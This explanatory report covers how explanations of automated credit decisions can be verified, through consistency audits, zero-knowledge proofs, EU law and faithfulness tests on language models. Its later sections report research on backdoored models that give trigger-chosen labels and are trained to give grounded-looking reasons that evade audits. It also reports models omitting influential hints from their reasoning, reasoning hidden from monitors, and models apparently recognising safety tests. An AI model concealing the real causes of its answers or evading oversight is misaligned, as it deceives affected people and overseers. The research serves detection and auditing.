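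*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues more broadly, with a proof sketch, that records of past cases can't establish that explanations are fair without assumptions about what causes what. It calls explanations fair if people with the same relevant features get the same explanations whichever protected group they belong to. Records might show, for example, that postcodes matter to decisions and differ between ethnic groups, but not whether a postcode is a relevant feature or a stand-in for ethnicity. An auditor with query access can answer the narrower question of whether changing the recorded sex or ethnicity changes the decision.

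An unfair bank can choose among true explanations, so it may not need false ones. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. They prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking from the explanations alone if the model, the method and the criterion could be anything.

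Even an auditor with access to the code can miss a provider's selective choice of explanations. In one test on the census data, the provider avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or family relationship, while claiming to choose those with the fewest changes. The auditor, who had the full code and the stated criterion, found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases and detected the deception in 8 of the first 100. When the auditor doesn't know the random seed, ordinary variation can hide the selection. The researchers ran the search with and without the restriction for each of 100 choices of seed. In 25 of these pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by the stated criterion.

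Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely less on detection and more on fixed, reproducible procedures. A provider who can choose the criterion after seeing the explanations can often find a respectable one that favours the explanation it wanted to give. Hinns and colleagues also show that limiting the model's complexity can expose some of these choices, because simple models can't produce every pattern of explanations. With a linear scorecard, for example, the closest counterfactuals for all refused applicants must point in the same direction, so two customers whose explanations point in different directions would know that at least one of them hadn't received the closest one.

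## How can a provider prove an explanation without revealing the model?

Fixed procedures are useful only if someone can confirm that the bank followed them. A bank can prove this without revealing its model by publishing a digital seal on the model and attaching to each explanation a short cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed explainer on the sealed model. For a small neural network, the bank can produce the proof in about a minute and the customer can check it in a fraction of a second. The proof doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model, so a biased model trained to give harmless-looking explanations would pass. EU law now sends disputes about secret credit models to regulators and courts, which can look for that bias if they have access to the model.

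### Sealing the model

A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of information without revealing it. The bank feeds the model's weights and a secret random number into a public function and publishes the resulting string. The commitment is binding, meaning the bank can't find different weights that give the same string, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the weights from the string. If the function used only the weights, a rival could try likely weights until some produced the published string. The bank can later show the weights and the random number to a regulator, who can rerun the function and confirm that it gives the published string.

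The idea goes back to a 1983 paper by Manuel Blum on how two people can flip a coin by telephone. One person commits to heads or tails, the other flips a coin and announces the result, and the first then reveals the call. The commitment stops the first person from changing the call, and the second gains nothing by lying about the coin because they don't know the call when they announce the result.

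### Proving a statement about a secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A claimant can prove that she qualifies without disclosing her income. In the loan case, the bank keeps its model secret and proves that the model it committed to refused this application and that the agreed explainer gives this explanation.

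Both sides know a calculation $P$ and a public input $x$, and the prover claims to know a secret $w$ for which $P(x,w)=1$. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of doing so. The verifier learns nothing about $w$ beyond the truth of the claim.

The check can be much quicker than the calculation. The bank's software breaks the calculation into small steps, such as additions and multiplications, and writes every intermediate value in a large table. It then turns the table into polynomials that satisfy a certain equation everywhere only if every row is correct. The bank commits to the polynomials, and the verifier checks the equation at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most ten million agree at no more than ten million points. The random point typically comes from a set of about $10^{76}$ numbers, so an incorrect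 table has less than a 1 in $10^{68}$ chance of passing. The software also mixes random values into the table, so the verifier learns nothing about the weights from the few numbers it sees.

### How ExpProof works

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to LIME. The bank first publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a random number $r_p$. The model's architecture is public, and LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment. Each applicant sends her application and her own random number, $r_v$. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof. Since the application is a public input to the proof, she can also see whether the bank has recorded a late payment by mistake.

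LIME needs random artificial inputs, and a bank that drew them alone could rerun the explainer until it liked the result. In ExpProof, a public function generates the inputs from the sum $r_p+r_v$, where $r_p$ is the bank's number and $r_v$ is the applicant's. As in the telephone coin flip, the bank fixes $r_p$ before it sees $r_v$, and the applicant chooses $r_v$ without seeing $r_p$. Two honest runs can still give different explanations, but the bank can't choose between them. But it could claim that the system had crashed and ask her for a new number, so someone should keep a record of failed attempts.

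The bank then proves the model's output for the applicant and for each artificial input. Because the same committed weights have to produce all these outputs, the bank can't make decisions with one model and explain them with a fairer one. It also can't use a different model for certain customers or replace the model after an audit without publishing a new commitment.

The remaining task is to prove that LIME's simple model is the best fit to those outputs. LIME finds the feature weights $w$ that minimise

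$$\ell(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\|Xw-y\|^2+\alpha\|w\|_1,$$

where $X$ contains the $n$ artificial inputs, $y$ contains the model's outputs for them, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for large weights. Finding the minimum takes many steps, and repeating them all inside a proof would be slow. ExpProof checks the answer instead. Every problem of this kind has a companion, called its dual, which here is to maximise

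$$g(v)=-\frac n2\|v\|^2-v^\top y,$$

with every entry of $X^\top v$ between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. No allowed $v$ can push $g(v)$ above the minimum of $\ell$. If the bank supplies a $w$ and a $v$ for which $\ell(w)-g(v)$ is at most $\epsilon$, its solution must be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible score. This difference is the duality gap.

With one feature and one artificial input, where $X=1$, $y=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the best weight is 0.8, which gives $\ell=0.18$. Setting $v=-0.2$ gives $g=0.18$ as well, so the gap is zero. Software that rounds its numbers might report a weight of 0.79, which gives a gap of 0.00005. If the bank reported 0.3 instead, the gap would be at least 0.125 whatever $v$ it supplied.

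The tolerance $\epsilon$ needs to be small. With $\epsilon=0.005$, the bank could report any weight from 0.7 to 0.9 in this example, which might let it reverse the order of two features with similar weights.

Proof software works only with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered their accuracy by about 1%. The proof covers the decision as well as the explanation, so a bank would have to use the rounded model for its lending too.

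### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on census incomes (14 features), credit-card defaults (23 features) and the German Credit data (20 features). Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, or roughly 600 weights for a model with 20 features. Their random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 artificial inputs and listed five features. The researchers used a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory but made no special effort to run the work in parallel.

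Across every version of standard LIME, proofs for the neural networks took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and were no larger than about 13 KB. The table gives averages for the version the researchers considered most practical and for BorderLIME, a variant that starts from the decision boundary.

| Model and explainer | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Size of proof |
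|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

Proofs for 9,000 decisions, at 1.17 minutes each, would take one such server about a week, or a month with BorderLIME. A bank could avoid most of this computation by producing proofs only for customers who ask. Checking a proof takes the customer very little work, whereas the consistency audits in the previous section need thousands of people to pool their cases. She does need checking software from someone other than the bank.

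### Starting from the decision boundary

LIME can fail for an applicant far from the approval threshold. If the model refuses her and all 300 artificial applicants around her, LIME has no approvals to compare with the refusals, so its explanation is empty. BorderLIME first looks for a nearby point where the decision flips, then runs LIME there.

The search starts at the applicant and moves in several random directions, in steps of length $\delta$, until the decision changes. It keeps the closest point where the decision changed. Ideally, $\delta$ is the stability radius, the largest distance within which no real applicant's decision changes. Yadav and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.15 instead of computing this radius, and took the smallest one that led to a flip for all 50 of their test cases.

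BorderLIME's explanations were as faithful as standard LIME's, and sometimes more so. Faithfulness here means the share of 1,000 nearby points on which the explanation and the model agreed. Where nearly everyone gets the same decision, even a poor explanation can score high on this measure.

The search may also stop far from the nearest point where the model's decision changes. The experiments began with five directions. If the boundary is flat and the model has 20 features, the closest crossing along five random directions is typically about four times as far away as the nearest point on the boundary. The resulting explanation could describe a part of the boundary that matters little to the applicant.

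### Larger models and other explainers

All of these figures are for tiny models and 300 artificial inputs. When Yadav and colleagues used 5,000 inputs, fidelity rose on every dataset, but a proof would then have to cover almost 17 times as many model outputs. They cite systems that prove the outputs of much larger networks, including language models, but one LIME explanation requires 301 outputs. Proving an explanation may therefore take far too many resources even when proving a single output is practical.

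Other explainers would need their own proofs. For SHAP, the bank would also have to commit to its reference data, which affect the scores. Proving that a counterfactual succeeds is easier, since the bank only has to prove one more output, the one for the altered application. To show that no closer application would succeed, its proof would have to cover every point within that distance. Yadav and colleagues point to their earlier method for proving a neural network's stability radius without revealing the network. A radius proved around one applicant would also show that no counterfactual lies within it.

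Banks can prove other facts about a hidden model. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model meets a fairness measure calculated from its weights and some aggregate information about its inputs. It doesn't need to run the model on any particular dataset, so it is much faster than proving the model's outputs one by one. Applicants who want explanations mainly to detect discrimination may find a direct proof of fairness more useful than a proof that LIME ran correctly, if they accept the fairness measure.

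### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the bank trains a model to discriminate by sex while ensuring that its LIME explanations mention only income and debt. If the bank commits to this model, uses it for every decision and runs LIME exactly as agreed, every proof will be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this. The system also doesn't stop a bank from committing to a single model that treats LIME's artificial inputs differently from real applications, as the manipulated crime model did.

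An honest bank can also attach a valid proof to a misleading explanation, because LIME describes some models badly even when it runs correctly.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the more general point that a zero-knowledge proof can convince people that a statement is true without helping them understand why. In its words, "Good explanations are compressions, not cryptography." The applicant learns about the model only from LIME's five features, and the proof only shows that the bank hasn't tampered with them.

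The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the decisions and explanations already reveal, but those can reveal a lot. If a bank uses a linear scorecard, disclosing one score and every slope exposes almost the whole model, though listing only five features would expose less.

### Proofs of training

A bank could rule out some of these tricks by proving how it trained the model. In a proof of training, it commits to the training data and shows that the agreed procedure, run on that data, produces the committed weights. This would expose a bank that had secretly added a reward for harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues do not include such proofs in their system but note that others have studied them extensively. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted decision trees.

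Proving the training takes much more computation than proving one explanation. The networks in the ExpProof experiments were trained for 400 passes through the data. If 800 of the 1,000 German Credit records were used for training, that is 320,000 model runs, over 1,000 times as many as one LIME explanation needs. Training also involves adjusting the weights. Specialised methods can reduce this computation, and the bank has to do it only once per model.

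An honest training run can still produce a biased model if the data are biased, and a commitment to the data doesn't show how the bank collected them. The bank could also train 50 models by the agreed procedure, each from a different random start, and keep the one with the most convenient explanations. Bordt and colleagues found that similarly accurate models can give very different explanations, so the bank's choice of model could matter. To prevent this kind of selection, the procedure would also have to fix the random start, perhaps by having the bank and a regulator draw it jointly.

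### Showing the model to a regulator or court

A bank can show its secret model to someone with a duty of secrecy instead of proving facts about it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how this should work when a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated credit assessment.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her a score that indicated very good credit, and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false. The court's expert proposed giving her the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. The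 list would have let her run a version of the consistency audit from the previous section.

The Court of Justice held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave her a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. But the Vienna court could accept an account of how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, the company had to explain the real one.

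A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer can see. The ruling also rejects an Austrian rule that generally denied customers access when a trade secret was at stake. It doesn't adopt the expert's list or give customers a right to verify the explanation themselves, so authorities and courts are largely responsible for checking it. The GDPR already lets data-protection authorities demand any information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

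A regulator with the model's weights can investigate questions nobody thought of in advance, whereas a zero-knowledge proof covers only the statement the parties agreed on. The regulator can run fidelity tests, search for hidden reliance on sex or ethnicity, and use formal methods that require the weights. But it needs skilled staff, and customers have to trust it.

| Problem | Does a proof of the explanation expose it? | Does a proof of training expose it? | Can a regulator with the weights find it? |
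|---|---|---|---|
| The bank explains decisions with a different model | Yes | No | Only by linking the weights to real decisions |
| The bank reruns LIME until it likes the result | Yes | No | Only with records of the runs |
| The bank trained the model to give misleading explanations | No | Yes, if the agreed procedure excludes this | Possibly, by testing the model |
| LIME describes the model badly | No | No | Yes, with fidelity tests |
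| The bank trained the model on skewed data | No | No | Possibly, with access to the data |

The two approaches work better together. A regulator who receives a set of weights doesn't know whether the bank uses them for real customers. If the bank has published a commitment, the regulator can check that the weights match it. Each customer's proof then shows that her decision came from the model the regulator inspected, while keeping the weights confidential.

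### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk AI system's output, which can include decisions with more human involvement. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. It gives the applicant an explanation but no access to the model and no way to check what the bank tells her.

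It is unclear whether a refused loan applicant can use Article 86 in December 2026. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III until 2 December 2027, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the uses affected. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the article has applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that its loan model won't count as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can invoke Article 86 against it before then.

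Before the postponement, BEUC, a European consumer organisation, asked for official guidance on the article. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it recommended that explanations contain enough information for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to a regulator. It also wanted companies that refuse to explain a decision to say why they refused within a short, fixed time. For now, an applicant whom the bank refused automatically can rely on the GDPR. The applicant's position is much less certain if a loan officer weighed the model's score against other evidence.

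## Do these tests work for explanations that language models write?

The fidelity tests only partly work for explanations that language models write. A verifier can check with little computation that an explanation cites real facts from the input, and can use a few extra queries to test whether those facts support the answer. Showing that the explanation names what caused the answer is still an open problem, and in recent measurements models often left out something that changed their answer. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text can reveal some of these omissions, but they need access to the model's internals and sometimes produce false descriptions.

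### How a written explanation differs from a list of scores

A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. With SHAP, the bank and a regulator can agree on a formula, settings and reference data, which define the correct scores even if nobody computes them exactly. Self-explanations have no such formula. The model writes them the same way it writes any other text, and its training rewarded text that reads well. A verifier may be able to confirm that the text came from the model by rerunning the same prompt with the same settings, but this integrity check doesn't show whether the text is true.

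Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model takes this text as input when it produces the answer, so the reasoning can affect it, unlike an explanation written afterward.

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a language model. The model receives the refused applicant's form, which lists her income of £30,000, two late payments, £12,000 of debt and two years at her address. The file also contains a note from the branch manager recommending refusal, though under the bank's rules such a note should not count. The model would have approved her without the note, but instead it writes some reasoning, refuses the loan and drafts a letter: "We refused your application because of two late payments and debts of £12,000."

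The letter involves three separate claims. The letter is grounded if her file contains the two facts. It supports the answer if those facts would lead the model to refuse. It describes the cause if those facts, rather than something else, made the model refuse her.

### Testing the letter

| Test | What the tester does | What the model does | Result for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | Looks up both facts in the file | – | Pass |
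| Sufficiency | Runs the model on the two facts alone | Refuses | Pass |
| Necessity | Deletes the two facts and keeps everything else, including the note | Refuses, now citing her short time at the address | Fail |
| Prediction | Changes the file to no late payments and £8,000 of debt, expecting an approval | Refuses | Fail |
| Intervention on the reasoning | Replaces the written reasoning with an argument that she can afford the loan | Approves | Pass |
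| Removing something the letter omits | Deletes only the manager's note | Approves | Fail |

The letter passes the sufficiency test even though the same two facts don't lead to a refusal in a full file without the note. The test blanks every other entry, so the model receives two bad facts and none of the good ones. A file with only two facts is also an off-manifold input, unlike any real application. An abductive explanation would make a much stronger claim, because it would have to guarantee a refusal for every combination of the other entries within a stated range.

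Failing the necessity test doesn't prove the letter false. If her income had been low enough to justify a refusal by itself, deleting the late payments and the debt would also have left the decision unchanged. The tester has to find out what else kept the decision unchanged, as in the last row. This is easy for someone who already suspects the note, but without a suspect, a tester with a 50-sentence file would have 50 single sentences and 1,225 pairs to try deleting.

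A prediction test needs a baseline, as it did for LIME. If a person who has read the letter predicts the model's decision correctly on 78 of 100 altered applications, and someone who hasn't read it gets 75 right, the letter adds only three correct predictions.

The intervention test works only on reasoning that comes before the answer. If changing the reasoning never changes the answer, the answer doesn't depend on it. Reasoning that does affect the answer can still be incomplete, as in the example, where the note led the model to write an argument about late payments, and that argument led to the refusal. Lanham and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found the effect on the answer varied substantially by task.

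### Checking whether reasons match the input

In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) tested grounding and support on models with a backdoor. Such a model labels ordinary text correctly but gives an attacker's chosen label whenever the text contains a hidden trigger. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a customer could plant a backdoor. The verifier doesn't know the trigger and can't see the model's weights. It can ask the model for a label with a short reason, and it has 256 ordinary examples for comparison.

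Their first audit measures how far the reason $r$ has drifted from the input $x$:

$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{words}}(x,r),\ G_{\text{clause}}(x,r)\}.$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the meaningful words in the reason that also appear in the input. $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the highest similarity between the reason and any one clause of the input, with rarer words counting for more. If the loan letter had given "unstable employment, recent bankruptcy" as the reason and only "employment" appeared in the file, $G_{\text{words}}$ would be 1/4. The drift would be 0.75, or less if some clause had a similarity above 1/4. The verifier calculates the drift for the ordinary examples and sets a threshold for each label so that about 5% of them exceed it.

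Liu and Zou tried this on two models with 7 billion parameters, five tasks and four kinds of backdoor. Without the audit, at least 98.7% of the inputs with a trigger received the attacker's label. The table gives the percentage of these inputs that received the attacker's label and passed the audit, as a range over the four kinds of backdoor.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (two tasks) | 0.0 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
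| Type of question | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Toxic comments | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| News topics | 1.2 to 50.3 | 1.0 |

The audit wrongly rejected at most 3.7% of ordinary inputs. Its one serious failure, the 50.3% result, was on a type of trigger that it detected almost every time on the other model.

The audit works because these attackers trained the model to change its label but not its reasons, so the reasons often no longer matched the text. A seemingly more thorough method, which prompts the model for step-by-step reasoning and then checks whether that reasoning agrees with the answer, did much worse. It missed more than 88% of the attacks in 36 of the 40 combinations of model, task and backdoor, presumably because a model can write a consistent argument for a wrong label.

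The signal disappears if the attacker also trains the model to give reasons that look grounded. In a separate test of such attacks on Qwen and news topics, the drift score separated attacks from ordinary inputs about as well as guessing, with an AUC between 0.37 and 0.57. Liu and Zou then added a second audit, which tests whether quotes from the text support the model's answer. It prompts the model for up to two exact quotes, then reruns it on each quote, on the quotes together, on the text without them, and on up to five sections of the text. This raised the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67. With a threshold that rejects 10% of ordinary inputs, 46% to 63% of the attacks still got through, compared with 69% to 92% for the drift score alone.

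The second audit is limited because it uses the compromised model to check itself. If a quote contains the trigger, the model also gives the quote the attacker's label, so the quote appears to support the decision. Liu and Zou conclude that "explanations are useful traces, not certificates". They report a strong signal on grounding and a partial one on support, and they treat cause as an open problem. Even without an attacker, the loan letter would pass the drift audit, because both facts in the letter are in the file.

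### Asking a model to quote its evidence

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured support and prediction on a model that nobody had tampered with. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled messages between industrial controllers as "normal" or "critical", and about 98% of its labels were correct. Each message was a short line of codes for properties such as its direction, function, length and timing. In a second call, the same model received the message and the label, quoted the codes that supported the label, and proposed one change to the message that should reverse the label.

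| Check | All messages | Critical | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message contains every quoted code | 100% | – | – |
| The quoted codes alone give the same label, with no loss of confidence | 95.6% | – | – |
| Removing the quoted codes changes the label | 73.2% | 95.3% | 44.2% |
| The model's proposed change reverses the label | 23.4% | – | – |

The gap between critical and normal messages probably exists because a single alarming code can make a message critical, while a normal message contains nothing alarming and still won't after a few codes are removed. A bank might find the same gap between its refusal and approval letters.

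The high figures would be more informative with a control. The messages are so short that three quoted codes can make up half of one, and deleting any half might change the label. Removing the same number of unquoted codes would show how much the model's choice of evidence matters, but Kong and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The lowest figure is for the part of a letter that an applicant is most likely to act on. "Clear one late payment and you will qualify" is a prediction about the model, and GPT-4o's predictions about itself failed more than three-quarters of the time. Newer models may do better, but the bank can test the prediction by running the changed application before it sends the letter. Kong and colleagues put the cost at $0.42 to $1.42 per 1,000 decisions, so a few extra runs would be cheap even with a much longer loan file.

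### How often written reasoning omits a cause

Researchers can measure omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

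Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the answer it suggested. The measure is then

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

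Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which reordered the answers without adding text.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Disclosure, single judge | Disclosure, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
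| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the single judge's count, the models disclosed 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. Two 32-billion-parameter models had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

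The branch manager's note most resembles an expert's opinion, and for that hint the two methods' results differ widely, at 54% and 97%. A keyword rule accepts any mention of the expert. If a model writes "a professor favours B, but let me work it out" and then concludes B, the rule counts the hint as disclosed, while a judge may decide that the model presented B as its own conclusion. The panel may also have missed some disclosures because it received at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and most of the models typically wrote more than that.

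Comparisons between studies are just as unreliable. Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The kind of hint can matter even more than the judge. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time in logic puzzles but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

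The result for final answers is more worrying for applicants, who see only that part. Keyword matching found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. That may be too strong, since the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for an explanation. Either way, a regulator who can read the reasoning will learn more than the applicant.

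A bank can run the same test on its own model. Suppose it takes 200 files that the model would otherwise approve and adds to each a manager's note recommending refusal. The model switches to a refusal in 60 of them, and 24 of the 60 letters mention the note. The disclosure rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 53%. The share of decisions that switched, 30%, is at least as important as the disclosure rate, because the note shouldn't change any decisions.

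Newer models may disclose less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) comes from an Anthropic team that studies the internals of models. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

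### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It uses the same kind of experiment, with a professor's supposed opinion as the hint, on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It also warns about the reverse error, in which a keyword check counts it as a success when a model mentions a hint that did not influence its reasoning.

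The loan letter shows why people can disagree about this. The intervention test confirmed that the refusal followed from the argument about late payments, so an engineer studying that step could fairly call the reasoning faithful. But the applicant wants to know whether she can contest the decision, and for her the omitted note is the most important fact in the file. In an adversarial setting, the bank also gains from leaving it out.

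Incomplete reasoning can still be good evidence about a model's general behaviour. Young notes that Baker and colleagues defend it as a monitoring tool on similar grounds. If the reasoning mentions an influential note 54% of the time, and the omissions are independent, an auditor who reads five affected files has a 98% chance of finding at least one mention. The applicant has only her own file, so her chance is 54%, provided the bank lets her read the reasoning.

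### Translating internal activity into text

A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to turn them into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on the same scale as the $R^2$ used to test LIME, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

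A description can score well on reconstruction and still be false. The score doesn't require the description to be readable either, so the researchers had to start the training from ordinary summaries to keep the text intelligible. A false detail may lower the score only slightly if the theme is right. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. A reader can catch that error by checking the text. A false statement about what the model was computing is much harder to catch, so the researchers turned to other kinds of evidence.

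One test intervened directly on the model's activation. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that "rabbit" was coming. The researchers rewrote the description around "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the activation. This redirected the rhyme about half the time. The test is similar to replacing the written reasoning in the loan example, but it changes the model's internal state instead of its text. The failures are hard to interpret because the description could have been wrong or the edit too crude.

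An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed up on this hypothesis and confirmed it when they found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

Some claims can't be checked against a record, such as the claim that a model is treating a situation as a safety test without writing that it is. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports signs of this in 16% of runs of a test about destructive actions while coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. The difference is in the expected direction, but nobody can check whether an individual explanation is true.

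The closest thing to a test with a known answer was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors with the new tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that had instilled it. Auditors without the tool succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

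The tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer at every position in a 500-token loan file would take 150,000 tokens. That would be practical for a bank reviewing one disputed decision, but hardly for every customer. Other tools avoid generating text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present one of these, the J++ lens, as a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates*. It converts an activation into a list of related words with one fixed calculation per layer. It can't invent a sentence, but it can return irrelevant words, so its developers added a filter for them.

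Anthropic used its activity-to-text tool in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the worry that written reasoning may reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. But the tool's descriptions can be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation. All these tools also need the model's activations, so an outside verifier, such as an applicant, would have to trust the bank to build the tool, run it and report the result honestly.

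### Which guarantees exist

Some guarantees do extend to language models, though each covers less than the claim that an explanation is true.

| What someone can guarantee | How | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains a quoted passage | An exact text search | Whether the passage mattered |
| The agreed model wrote the text | A zero-knowledge proof of the model's output | Whether the text is true |
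| Altered words appear among the top-ranked ones | Wang and Jia's certificate for an ensemble | Anything about text the model writes |
| The answer follows from the stated rule | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Why the model wrote that program |
| Certain facts settle the decision within a small range | Running the model on every combination | Everything outside the range |
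| Fewer than 1% of letters fail a stated test | 300 random letters with no failures | Which letters fail, and whether the test is the right one |

Young attributes the program approach to Lyu and colleagues. The model might translate the bank's lending policy into a rule such as "refuse if there are two or more late payments and debt is above £10,000", which ordinary software would apply to each form. A letter quoting the rule would accurately explain the decision, and the manager's note couldn't affect the result unless the rule mentioned it. Young points out that the approach doesn't work for open-ended reasoning, which nobody can translate into a program.

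Running every combination is practical only for very small ranges. Suppose the bank wants to show that the applicant's income alone guarantees a refusal when late payments vary from one to three, debt from £8,000 to £16,000 in steps of £1,000, and time at her address from zero to four full years. With everything else fixed, there are 135 versions of her file, and running them all would take about two minutes at the 0.91 seconds per call that Kong and colleagues measured. If all 19 other features varied over five bands each, there would be 19 trillion versions. The bank would also have to fix the model version and make its output repeatable, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

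Language models are still far too large for the formal methods that avoid running every combination. Certificates of stability don't work for free text either, because they would require an exact rule for when two differently worded letters give the same reasons.

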